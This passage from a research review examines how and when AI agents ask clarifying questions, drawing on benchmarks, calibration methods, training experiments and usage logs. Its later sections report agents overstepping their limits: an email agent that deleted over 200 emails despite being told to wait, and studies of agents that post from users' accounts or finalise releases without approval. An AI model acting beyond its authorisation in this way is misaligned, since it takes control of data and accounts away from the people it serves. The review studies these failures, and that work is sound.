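GPT-5.2 asked most often in *LHAW*, whereas the later GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 asked least often in HiL-Bench. The gaps in *LHAW* are also in the request itself, where an agent can see them before it starts. The HiL-Bench results therefore don't show that GPT models in general fail to notice gaps.

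A low rate of asking isn't always a fault. Pu and colleagues ran every incomplete task several times and kept some in which agents reliably inferred what was missing, including 35 of the 100 programming tasks. Sonnet 4.5 passed 79% of the programming tasks with nobody to ask, and being able to ask didn't improve its score. GPT-5.2's score rose from 69% to 91% when it could ask.

### Asking that turns out to be guessing

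An agent may ask for help without having noticed that anything is missing. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 22 models that can interpret images. In one task, the model has to name an object hidden behind coloured blocks. It can pick one of four names, answer "I do not know", or suggest that the user move the blocks, which gets it a clearer picture. Other tasks use blurred photos, half-finished sketches or unhelpful camera angles. The researchers left out images that models often recognised at first sight, so nearly all the remaining images required the model to make a suggestion.

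The models were right 79.8% of the time on average with a clear view, but about 17% of the time when they had to ask for one. With the hidden objects, accuracy fell from 98.3% to 8.2%. When 17 of the models answered in their own words, none made a useful suggestion in more than 11% of its replies.

Some models picked suggestions fairly often. To test whether they understood them, De Min and colleagues replaced the sensible suggestions with senseless ones, such as rewinding the video when the picture was a sketch. LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna chose a suggestion 37% of the time before the swap and 49% after it. It seems to have picked suggestions to avoid answering "I do not know", without recognizing which ones would help. Three models that had rarely picked suggestions did so 60% to 90% less often after the swap, so their original choices probably reflected some understanding.

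Those three models usually guessed a name or chose "I do not know". A model that admits it doesn't know when it could have asked for a better view has missed a chance to ask, but it wasn't overconfident. Training reduced the problem in two of the models. However, most of the 22 models are small or old by current standards, and choosing from a list is very different from interrupting a user in the middle of a job.

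A test from November 2026 applies a similar check to planning agents. In *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), an agent draws up delivery routes, staff rotas and other plans for an operator who knows facts that the records lack. Some of these facts change the best plan, for example that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00. Others sound just as important but change nothing, for example that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40. A solver works out the difference without relying on the agent's beliefs. For a fact h, it computes

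$$\Delta_h=\min_x\,\max\{\ell(x;\theta),\;\ell(x;\theta_h)\},$$

where θ is the problem without the fact and θ_h the problem with it. The loss ℓ of a plan x is 1 if nobody could carry it out, and otherwise the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, up to a maximum of 1. If one plan is best in both problems, Δ is zero and the question isn't worth asking.

Four recent models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the lookalikes. They were only slightly better at finding useful facts than useless ones, so much of their questioning resembled working through a list of likely topics. Choosing better questions would help more than asking more of the same kind. Their first plans were impossible to carry out on 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts.

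### The newest models

Scores on HiL-Bench have risen steeply. In early December 2026, Scale Labs listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3, GPT-6 Astra at 65.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59.0. The scores are unlabelled, but they are probably the percentage of tasks passed in three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.3 on the same list and 24 in the original paper, so Scale may have changed the procedure, and only scores within the list are comparable. By the same rough arithmetic as before, a model with a 77% pass rate finds nearly four-fifths of the gaps, compared with about three-fifths for Opus 4.6.

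Fable 5.2 now passes about as many of HiL-Bench's incomplete tasks as earlier models passed with full information. This is strong evidence against the claim that language models can't tell when to ask. How far it applies to ordinary use is less clear, because HiL-Bench instructs agents to ask and developers can train on the two-thirds of its tasks that are public.

Agents asked much less often in tests in other settings. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol played a text-based science game with parts of its instructions removed. It could ask questions, but it asked none in 59 of the 62 cases where it succeeded with the full instructions and failed with the incomplete ones. The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching* reports a similar weakness in web research. None of eleven models correctly answered more than 43.1% of ambiguous research questions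 unless the prompt warned them about ambiguity, and searching again often worked less well than guessing.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different habits. On information-finding tasks, where the users left out the most, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, 24% were about something the user had left out and 53% about something the user had already stated.

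These figures also depend on how the simulated user replies. Tang and colleagues ran their planning test with 19 real people as well. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, people left out the fact that would have corrected it in 43% of their replies, while an ordinary simulated user left it out in 7%. A simulated user can also be wrong. In one *PersonaCUABench* task, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and the agent failed every time.

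## Experiments that change the asking rule or train agents to ask

Tests with incomplete tasks measure how often agents ask questions, but a low rate can have several causes. Changing one part of an agent can help separate them. If overconfidence keeps an agent from asking, correcting its confidence signal should lead it to ask more of the questions that matter and fewer of the others. If the agent starts asking good questions while its confidence stays just as inflated, something besides overconfidence was also keeping it from asking.

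Most of these experiments change several things at once. Researchers who give an agent a better confidence signal usually also tell it to ask whenever the signal is low. The results show how much the signal helps an agent that follows this rule, but not why an agent with no such rule fails to ask.

### A threshold taken from past cases

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past cases to work out which options an agent can rule out. Unlike rescaling, it doesn't change the agent's confidence. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it to robots under the name KnowNo. In one example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the robot can see a plastic bowl and a metal one.

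The robot's language model first proposes several actions, and the software adds "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and its token probabilities give each option a score. In the file case, a developer who accepts an error rate of 10% could set up the rule as follows:

1. Collect 99 past requests and record what each user turned out to want.
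2. For each request, note the probability that the model gave to the right option.
3. Rank these 99 probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 90th as the cut-off. Suppose it is 15%.
4. For a new request, keep every option with a probability of at least 15%. Act if only one option survives, and ask if more than one does.

If the model gives 60% to "created long ago", 33% to "not opened lately" and less than 15% to everything else, two options remain and the agent asks. If the model gives 92% to "created long ago", the agent deletes the files without asking.

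Let τ be the cut-off, ε the accepted error rate and y* the right option for a new request x. The guarantee is

$$P\bigl(y^*\in C(x)\bigr)\ge 1-\varepsilon,\qquad C(x)=\{\,y: p(y\mid x)\ge\tau\,\}.$$

If the new request comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, the probability of its right option is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and 90 of those places are at or above the cut-off. If the user always picks the right option when the agent asks, the agent therefore chooses correctly at least 90% of the time.

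This guarantee holds even when the model is overconfident. Suppose a model regularly gives 97% to one reading and 2% to another, and the second is often right. Many of the correct options in the calibration set will then have a probability of 2%, so the cut-off falls to about 2%, both readings meet it, and the agent asks. The guarantee also holds for a model whose probabilities rank options badly, but the cut-off falls so low that the agent asks about nearly everything.

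Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on simulated robots, on a robot arm at a table, and on a mobile robot in a kitchen. It reached the success rates set in advance and needed 10% to 24% less human help than the methods they compared it with. Adjusting the threshold to past results can therefore improve a robot's decisions about when to ask, without changing the model. But the robots had to follow the rule, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have done without it.

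The guarantee limits the error rate across all requests, so the rate can be higher among those where the agent acts without asking. With an error rate of 10% over 1,000 requests, the right option may be missing from the remaining options 100 times. If the agent acts alone on 300 of them and all 100 misses are in that group, a third of its unsupervised actions are wrong.

New requests must also resemble the calibration set, because a different mix can break the guarantee, just as it can worsen average calibration. Suppose the surviving set includes the right option for 92% of routine requests and 52% of novel ones. The overall rate is 90% when 5% of requests are novel, but 84% when 20% are.

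Later work relaxes this requirement by adjusting the rule during use. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, update the error rate α that the rule aims for after every case:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\varepsilon-\mathrm{err}_t).$$

Here err is 1 if the surviving set left out the right option and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With γ = 0.01 and ε = 10%, a miss lowers α by 0.009, so the agent keeps more options in the set next time, and a success raises α by 0.001. The long-run error rate approaches ε however the cases change. But the update requires knowing the right option after every case, and an agent that acts without asking may never learn what it was.

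Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) address that problem in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, where a robot learns from a person who gives feedback only now and then. Their method models how likely feedback is at each step. When the person changed how they wanted the task done, the robot's uncertainty rose and it asked for more help than robots using earlier methods. Such a change resembles the new colleague giving "old" a different meaning. The guarantee holds only in the long run, so it doesn't protect the first folder the agent gets wrong.

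### A separate number for doubt about the request

Matsnev's two-number design tests more directly what keeps language-model agents from asking. The agent rates its uncertainty about the request separately from its confidence in its action. Matsnev removed details from half the tasks in two simulations. In the household one, "put a clean mug on the desk" might become "put a mug somewhere". The table compares agents that stated only their confidence in the action with agents that also rated their uncertainty about the request and had to ask when it was 0.5 or higher. F1 combines precision and recall, like Ask-F1, but counts tasks instead of gaps.

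| Model, household tasks | Incomplete tasks where it asked | F1 | Tasks where it was right to ask or not ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26% → 48% | 0.37 → 0.64 | 55% → 76% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 90% → 93% | 0.77 → 0.72 | 75% → 64% |
| GLM-4.7 | 5% → 61% | 0.09 → 0.67 | 59% → 69% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 30% → 74% | 0.43 → 0.64 | 52% → 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20% → 73% | 0.30 → 0.72 | 51% → 72% |
| Average | 34% → 70% | 0.39 → 0.68 | 58% → 68% |

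The average F1 rose by 73%, but an agent that asked about every task would score about 0.67, almost the same as the new average. The last column is better evidence because the same agent would score only about 50% there. The average gain in that column is ten percentage points.

GPT-5.1 improved most clearly, asking more often about incomplete tasks and less often about complete ones. Its published rates imply that it originally asked about 9 of 35 incomplete tasks and 5 of 34 complete ones. With the second number, it asked about 15 of 31 incomplete tasks and 1 of 39 complete ones. DeepSeek already asked about most incomplete tasks, and the new prompt mainly added needless questions.

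With the new prompt, GPT-5.1 asked better questions even though its stated confidence in its actions stayed well above its success rate, so overconfidence in its actions can't be the only reason it failed to ask under the earlier prompt. But the new prompt made three changes at once, and the comparison doesn't show which one mattered. It added a second number for the agent to report, an instruction to check whether the user probably had an unstated preference, and a requirement to ask a question when that number was high.

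Matsnev changed only the threshold for asking in the prompt. When it rose from 0.5 to 0.75, GPT-5.1 went from asking about 48% of incomplete household tasks to asking about 4%. The instructions for spotting gaps stayed the same, so the model probably still noticed many gaps but rated them around 0.5, which was now too low to require a question. For DeepSeek, the higher threshold removed needless questions and raised F1 from 0.72 to 0.88, so no single threshold suits every model.

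The shopping simulation gave a different result for GPT-5.1. Matsnev removed details such as colour and material from the requests, leaving the type of product and the price. The model asked for clarification on 9% of these incomplete requests when it rated them with one number, and on 11% when it used two. The rule required it to ask at 0.5 or higher, so unless it ignored the rule, it must have rated most of the requests lower. This looks like overconfidence about the request itself, but it may also be a reasonable reading, since a person who asks only for a cheap shirt might be happy with any colour.

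### Agents that compute what a question is worth

An agent can also estimate the value of each question directly. Dong and colleagues had a language model assign probabilities to a list of possibilities, such as 100 animals or 15 diseases. For each candidate question, the model also predicted the possible answers and estimated how each answer would change the probabilities. The software then used the value-of-information formula to calculate the question's value from these estimates.

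They compared this agent with agents that asked a fixed number of questions, asked whenever their stated confidence was below a threshold, or never asked. They tried nine settings and kept the best. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the guessing and diagnosis tasks. The score is the reward for right answers minus a penalty for the questions asked.

| Cost of a question | Best alternative | Its score | Score when computing the value |
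|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | ask below 90% confidence | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | ask below 90% confidence | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | always ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | ask below 50% confidence | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

Dong and colleagues report that computing the value of asking matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It needed no tuning, whereas the best confidence threshold fell from 90% to 50% as the penalty for asking rose. An agent that was just told to ask when it needed to did consistently worse than these more structured methods despite using the same model, so some of its mistakes came from how it decided whether to ask rather than from what it knew.

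But the agent in these games had a complete list of possibilities, so it could never fail to consider the right one. The experiment therefore tests the asking rule without a main source of unknown unknowns.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, an agent whose model proposes possible intentions behind a request (five in the question-answering test), so it doesn't need a fixed list. The model scores how well each intention fits the conversation, and the software divides the scores by their total to get probabilities. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers and compares the value of asking with the value of acting.

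REVOIR can also account for a user who corrects mistakes. In one test, a small Llama model answered ambiguous factual questions, and a simulated user could correct wrong answers. With REVOIR, the model asked one question and needed 1.25 corrections on average, and scored 0.564 for correctness. An ordinary prompted agent using the same model asked 4.45 questions and needed 0.64 corrections to score 0.568. REVOIR therefore achieved nearly the same score with less than half as many questions and corrections combined.

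In the second test, an agent cooked meals in a simulated kitchen for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it could see examples of other users. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many. The baselines, including this model, didn't account for the burden of questions, so their design partly explains the difference in the number of questions.

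### When the beliefs behind the calculation are overconfident

Both methods depend on the model's own probabilities, so overconfidence can make the computed value of asking too high or too low. Suppose a wrong deletion wastes ten minutes, the agent currently has a 60% chance of being right, and a partial answer would raise that to 80%. The question's true value is two minutes, because the answer would cut the chance of a wrong deletion by 20 percentage points.

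| What the agent believes | Value it computes |
|---|---|
| 60% now, 80% after an answer | 2 minutes |
| 90% now, 95% after an answer | 0.5 minutes |
| 60% now, 95% after an answer | 3.5 minutes |

If a question takes one minute, the agent in the second row fails to ask it when it should. If a question takes three minutes, the agent in the third row asks when it shouldn't, because it overestimates what it will know afterwards. The same kind of overestimate could explain why Dong and colleagues' agent scored below zero when the penalty for asking was highest, although it would have scored zero by never asking. The researchers didn't vary the models' calibration to see how it affected the number of questions they asked.

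The way REVOIR turns scores into probabilities may offset some overconfidence. In the question-answering test, the model scores each of the five intentions from 0 to 10. An intention scored 10 gets a probability of 95% only if the other four scores add up to about half a point. Scores of 9, 4, 1, 1 and 1 give the leading intention just 56%. So a model that would state near certainty if asked directly may end up with a fairly cautious belief, which may be partly why REVOIR asks.

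REVOIR's calculation doesn't help if the user's real intention is not among the five. If the same action is best under all five, REVOIR computes no benefit from asking, as in the contracts example. Overconfidence also lowers the estimated chance that the user will correct the agent. The software calculates this chance as one minus the largest probability, so an agent that is 95% sure of one intention puts the chance of a correction at only 5%.

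### More reasoning and fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether reasoning for longer helps a model notice missing information. They ran an ordinary agent based on GPT-5.4-mini, which decided for itself whether to ask, at five levels of reasoning effort, from none to very high. Above the low setting, the agent asked very few questions, and its answers didn't improve consistently. They found similar trends with other reasoning models.

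The models may have spent the extra reasoning on writing a better answer rather than on deciding whether to ask. Longer reasoning could also have made them surer of one interpretation, but the experiment didn't measure confidence, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

An agent that asks no question may still have noticed the ambiguity. Given the question "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", neither Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite nor GPT-5.4-mini asked which version of the film the user meant, but Gemini listed the actors in several versions and GPT named only the actor from 1947. For a factual question, a longer answer that covers several readings is often better than interrupting the user. An agent can't do this when it has to delete one set of files and keep the other.

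In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested models on tasks that included school maths problems with a necessary number removed. A model abstained correctly if it asked for clarification, said it didn't know or otherwise declined to answer. Relative to their performance on complete problems, reasoning models were worse at abstaining than instruction-tuned versions of the same models.

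The reasoning models usually mentioned the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning, but then carried on, sometimes guessing a typical value for the missing number. Overconfidence doesn't easily explain why a model would identify a gap and then fill it with a guess. However, the prompt had already warned that information might be missing, and another language model judged which sentences mentioned a gap, so some early mentions may only repeat the warning.

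The researchers then trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with three different rewards. One rewarded only correct answers and correct abstentions. Another also penalised long reasoning. A third, called SURE, penalised reasoning that continued after the model had found the gap:

$$r=0.5+0.5\,\mathrm{acc}-0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n},$$

where acc is 1 if the model answers or abstains correctly and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences, and k is the first sentence that identifies missing information. A model that finds the gap in sentence 10 and abstains after sentence 40 earns 0.625. If it stops at sentence 12, it earns 0.917.

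| Training | Reasoning tokens on unanswerable problems | Change in accuracy on answerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,261 | |
| Correctness only | 1,170 | −0.02 |
| Correctness and length penalty | 243 | −0.09 |
| SURE | 591 | −0.03 |

All three rewards increased correct abstention, by about 0.175 on average. Rewarding correctness alone did so while shortening the reasoning by only 7%, so it was enough to reward the model for declining to answer unanswerable problems, and shorter reasoning wasn't necessary. SURE's main advantage was halving the reasoning's length with little loss of accuracy on complete problems.

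### Training agents to ask

The models in that experiment could earn the reward by declining to answer. An agent that has to finish a job must also ask for the right information and use it. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B to do this on HiL-Bench, where every task has several gaps. They trained on 120 tasks from one domain, either programming or database questions, and held out 30 tasks per domain for testing.

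The model got a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also got a reward equal to the fraction of the task's gaps it had found. It got no reward for completing the task. On new tasks, training improved precision, recall and the share of tasks the model completed. Training on database questions also improved asking on programming tasks, and vice versa, though by less than training in the same domain.

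The reward made it profitable to ask even when the model was far from sure that anything was missing. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one earns 0.3 plus a quarter of a point at the end. If h is the chance that a question will find a gap, asking pays when

$$0.55\,h-0.1\,(1-h)>0,$$

which means when h is above about 15%. A model with unchanged beliefs could therefore learn to ask much more often.

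Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty that it couldn't resolve alone. The rise in precision partly supports this, because a model that merely asked more would probably find fewer gaps in the task information per question. But the model could also have learned to word questions so that the simulated human accepts them, which would help in both domains. HiL-Bench also has no tasks with complete information, from which the model could learn when no question is needed.

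De Min and colleagues trained two of the image models in ProactiveBench with reinforcement learning, after which the models asked for a better view more often, even in situations unlike those in training. Some untrained models had picked even senseless suggestions, so a higher rate of asking doesn't by itself show that the trained models recognised that they needed a better view. Offering the trained models senseless suggestions would be a good way to check.

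CLEAT rewards questions only if they improve the result. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, trained Qwen3-4B by running the same conversation forward in two ways. In one, the agent asks about a particular detail and then continues. In the other, it continues without that question, though it may still ask others later. The value of asking about detail z after conversation h is the difference in average results:

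$$\hat g(h,z)=\bar U_{\text{ask about }z}-\bar U_{\text{continue}}.$$

Suppose an agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline. Asking which airline the user prefers reveals something about the user but can't change the choice, so the question's value is zero. If asking when the user has to arrive raises the success rate from 50% to 80%, that question's value is 0.3.

A small additional model, the controller, learns to predict these values, and the main model learns from the same pairs of runs. During use, the agent asks about the detail with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero. Because the values come from results, they can be positive even when the agent's beliefs imply that an answer would change nothing. The agent can still miss a detail if the software that lists possible questions leaves it out.

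The table shows two of the ten tests. The second measures how often a model correctly judges whether a request is complete.

| Method, using Qwen3-4B | Travel planning | Judging whether a request is complete |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.7% | 65.7% |
| Value of questions estimated by prompting | 49.2% | 71.9% |
| Training on task results alone | 42.3% | 66.1% |
| Training on example conversations | 50.5% | 77.5% |
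| CLEAT | 63.7% | 84.0% |

CLEAT had the highest average in all ten tests, but some leads were less than one percentage point and could be due to chance. On travel planning, the trained model still scored 59.5% without the controller, so most of the improvement came from the model. Training on task results alone improved travel planning but hardly changed how well the model judged whether a request was complete. Rewarding only success therefore teaches a model little about when to ask, because a lucky guess and a useful question can receive the same reward.

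Huang and colleagues needed a simulated user so they could restart a conversation from the same point. A developer can't do that with real people, and their experiments haven't shown that the method's questions would suit real people.

### Whether training improves noticing or makes asking pay

These results have two possible explanations. Training may teach a model to notice gaps that it used to miss, which would reduce overconfidence about the request. Or the model may already notice many of the gaps and learn that asking about them gets more reward than guessing.

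An agent can get better at deciding when to ask without getting better at noticing what is missing. For example, a model might notice half of the gaps in requests but never ask, because it has learned that finishing the job earns a reward. If asking starts to earn a reward too, the model will ask about half of the incomplete requests and few of the complete ones. It will look much better at telling them apart, although it notices no more than before. CLEAT's higher score for judging requests and the gains in precision and recall on HiL-Bench are both consistent with this.

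The main results for HiL-Bench, CLEAT and SURE don't compare a model's confidence before and after training. Such a comparison would help show what training changed, and it should cover confidence about what the request means as well as about the action. If a trained model asks more but gives each reading of an ambiguous word such as "old" the same probability as before, the reward changed how it acts on its uncertainty. If it used to give one reading 99% and now gives it 60%, training changed the uncertainty. Before and after training, researchers could also have the model list any information missing from a request, with no reward for asking.

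The closest available evidence is the models' reasoning in Tsvilodub's experiment. In the 4-billion-parameter models, SURE hardly changed how many tokens came before the first mention of missing information, but the models abstained correctly more often. This suggests that training mainly changed what they did after noticing the gap. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the first mention came earlier, so noticing may have improved as well. However, the position of the first mention doesn't show how many gaps the models never mentioned.

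For gaps that are visible in the request, rewards and rules probably explain more of the improvement than better noticing does. GPT-5.1 stopped asking about household tasks when only the threshold changed, and the small reasoning models often mentioned a missing number even before they were trained to stop at one. HiL-Bench is harder to interpret because most of its gaps appear only after the agent explores the files or the database. A model that learns to expect a reward for finding gaps may start looking for them and so notice more.

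## Records of agents in everyday use

In the tests and training experiments, researchers decided what information was missing and who would supply it. Records of ordinary work show how often agents ask when nobody has left information out on purpose. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It measures activity in turns. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when Claude finishes, Claude asks a question, or the user interrupts.

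### How often Claude Code asks

Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex goals as on the simplest ones. Anthropic gives the percentages only in a chart. *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Cosmic, reports that on the most complex goals Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%. These figures fit Anthropic's statement that Claude asks more often than people interrupt it. Claude's rate of asking, about one turn in six, is the main evidence against the view that agents never consult people.

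Anthropic suggests that Claude has some calibration about its own uncertainty, but warns that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Claude may also ask more often on complex goals simply because they usually take more steps, and it can ask at each one. An agent that asked at random on 1% of its steps would ask in 7.7% of turns with eight steps and 16.5% of turns with eighteen, so it would ask about twice as often on harder work even if it couldn't judge its own uncertainty. Longer turns also give people more chances to interrupt, yet interruptions rose only slightly. This is some evidence against the simpler explanation, but interruptions may have stayed low because people pay less attention to long jobs.

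Claude itself sorted the reasons for stopping, using a sample of 500,000 completed turns. These were the most common.

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

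Some of these stops have little to do with confidence, since an agent without a password has to ask for it however well calibrated it is. If the same shares hold for questions on the most complex goals, Claude asks about a vague or incomplete request in only about 2% of turns on those goals. The figure rises to about 8% if it includes questions about which approach to take, some of which also settle what the user wants.

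Some of the asking comes from training. In another post, Anthropic describes putting Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforcing the choice to pause instead of making an assumption. In its constitution for Claude, the company also favours raising concerns or seeking clarification over acting on assumptions. Anthropic says it is trying to strike a balance, because an agent that stops at every question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful. It cites the higher rate of questions on complex tasks as a sign that the training has an effect, but gives no figures for a model without that training. Product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude shows its plan before carrying it out, may also affect the rate.

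Claude asked for clarification much less often in independent logs. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected nearly 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to make them public. In the Claude Code sessions, Claude asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, and users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. Users therefore interrupted more often than Claude asked, the opposite of what Anthropic found.

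The two studies may count different things as questions. Baumann and colleagues' example of a question uses a tool that shows the user a list of options. Across the agents, the logs contain 8,601 calls to this tool and about 229,000 user prompts, or nearly four calls per hundred prompts. That is close to the rate they report, so they may have missed questions that Claude wrote as ordinary text. Agents also asked more often when the user wanted code written or changed (6.8% of turns) than when the user wanted code explained or tested (2.7%). Claude Code does ask questions, but these records leave its usual rate very uncertain.

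### What the logs leave out

Even an exact rate of asking wouldn't show whether an agent asked the right questions. In *PersonaCUABench*, more than half of the agents' questions were about things the user had already said.

Logs also don't show when an agent should have asked a question but didn't. If an agent deletes the invoice template without asking what "old" means, the log contains a request, a command and a message that the job is done, just as it would if the agent had deleted the right files. Having Claude classify the sessions doesn't solve this problem, because a request that seemed clear to Claude as the agent may also seem clear to it as the classifier. Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where it could, but privacy rules prevent its staff from reading the underlying sessions.

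How often users interrupt an agent is a poor measure of how often it fails to ask when it should, because interruptions depend on how people supervise it. New users of Claude Code interrupt in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also more often let Claude act without approving each step, so they have more reason to step in later. People may also check what an agent is doing without the agent asking. By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve each action, and in SWE-chat, users often interrupted just after Claude had finished a plan.

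Corrections after the agent has finished are more informative. Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back after about 46% of prompts. But a user may push back because the code crashed or because they changed their mind, and asking first might not have helped in either case. The small model that labelled the prompts also matched human judgement on only 79% of a test sample when separating pushback from other prompts.

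Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, come closer to identifying missed questions. In 20,574 coding sessions, they found 16,118 cases where a developer corrected or objected to what an agent had done. In 26.95% of these, the agent had misread what the developer wanted. In 44.10% of the misreadings, the developer had left out something important and the agent had filled the gap with a plausible guess. For example, one developer wanted numbered pages, but the agent built a page that scrolls endlessly.

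That makes about 1,900 cases in which a question might have prevented a wrong guess. The agent shouldn't necessarily have asked in all of them, because asking may have been more trouble than it was worth. Judging that requires knowing how often agents guess wrong on such requests, which can't be calculated from this sample because it leaves out all the correct guesses. It also leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed and those that developers fixed without comment. The causes are uncertain too, because the model that assigned them agreed with human experts 72% of the time and couldn't determine a cause in 26.85% of cases. The study also isn't independent of SWE-chat, since 5,785 of its sessions come from an early release of that dataset.

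Only 11 of the cases involved damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those, the agent had crossed an explicit limit, for example by finalising a software release without confirmation. When the user has already told the agent to ask, uncertainty about a vague request can't easily explain why it didn't.

### An instruction that dropped out of memory

An agent can fail to ask even when the user has told it to. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw, an AI agent that ran on her own computer. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", but it deleted more than 200 emails without asking.

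Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's post, in which she says she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her computer. Her screenshots show a command that the agent had labelled "Nuclear option", meant to delete every email from before 15 February except those on a list to keep. Goldman (2026) reports that the same set-up had worked for weeks in a test inbox, and that Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake".

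The real inbox was larger. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long job fills that space, the agent's software may replace earlier text with a shorter version, a process called context compaction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that compaction made the agent lose Yue's instruction to wait.

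If that explanation is right, the agent may not have been overconfident, because it no longer had the instruction that required it to ask. It might have been correct to think that its commands would complete the task as the remaining text described it. Using the weeks in the test inbox to recalibrate its confidence wouldn't have helped, because those weeks had gone well.

Overconfidence may still have played a part, since a more cautious agent might have asked before deleting hundreds of emails even if it hadn't been told to ask. The lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent continued while Yue was telling it to stop, although the software may not have passed on her messages in time.

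Agents are much more likely to check first when the request says the user wants to review. In PersonaCUABench, on tasks that required an action, they asked in 78% of cases where the user wanted to review first and 16% where the user told them to act. A rule that requires approval before every deletion is safer built into the email software than written in the prompt, where the agent can lose it.

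### Agents that exceed their authority

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents do things their users haven't authorised. Its opening example closely resembles Yue's case. The researchers built 286 tasks from 44 real incidents and made sure an agent could complete each one without overstepping. A simulated user replied to the agent's questions and refused any proposal that went beyond the request.

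Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agent did something the user hadn't authorised in 19.2% of the runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the combinations of model, effort and harness. For example, a user asked for help with a programming error and allowed the agent to consult a forum, but the agent posted a reply from the user's account.

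The study doesn't separate agents that misjudged their authority from agents that knew its limits and ignored them, because the test didn't measure what the agent believed about its authority. Another model judged whether the agent had taken the unauthorised action, and its verdicts matched a human's on 97 of 100 sampled runs.

The design leaves room for both explanations. The researchers tried to keep the agent from seeing any text that revealed the exact limit, so it had to infer the limit from the request and the situation, and could infer it wrongly. Some tasks recreate the problem in Yue's inbox by giving the agent so much material that it may lose track of an early restriction, though it can reread the restriction. Other tasks offer a quicker method than the authorised one, and an agent might use it while knowing that the user wouldn't allow it.

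Agents overstepped about as often at high reasoning effort (19.1% of runs) as at low effort (19.3%). In matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the action would cause direct harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Ji and colleagues found a similarly weak response to danger in maintenance jobs.

Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs where they asked the user something before finishing the task, and in 21.6% of the runs where they didn't. This doesn't prove that asking prevented violations, because the agents may have asked more often on tasks where the limit was easier to see. Zhang and colleagues say that showing a causal benefit would require studies with real users. Claude Sonnet 5 asked most often, in 45.6% of runs, but GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped least.

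Judging from the rates, agents overstepped without asking first in about 1,010 runs. The user was available in all of them and would have refused the action. Many of these runs probably involved a missed question, and Zhang and colleagues could find them because they had defined the limits in advance. In about 300 other runs, the agent asked something and overstepped anyway. It may have asked about a different matter, ignored the answer or acted before asking.

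*Permitted but Unauthorized*, a follow-up from November 2026, gives several agents on a shared system an explicit list of which agent is responsible for which task, to reduce doubt about the limits. An agent that has the list is less likely to misjudge its authority. The paper examines which models take on another agent's task when they would benefit from it, and what reasons the others give for declining. But the reasons one agent gives for declining don't explain why another went ahead.

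### A log that could count missed questions

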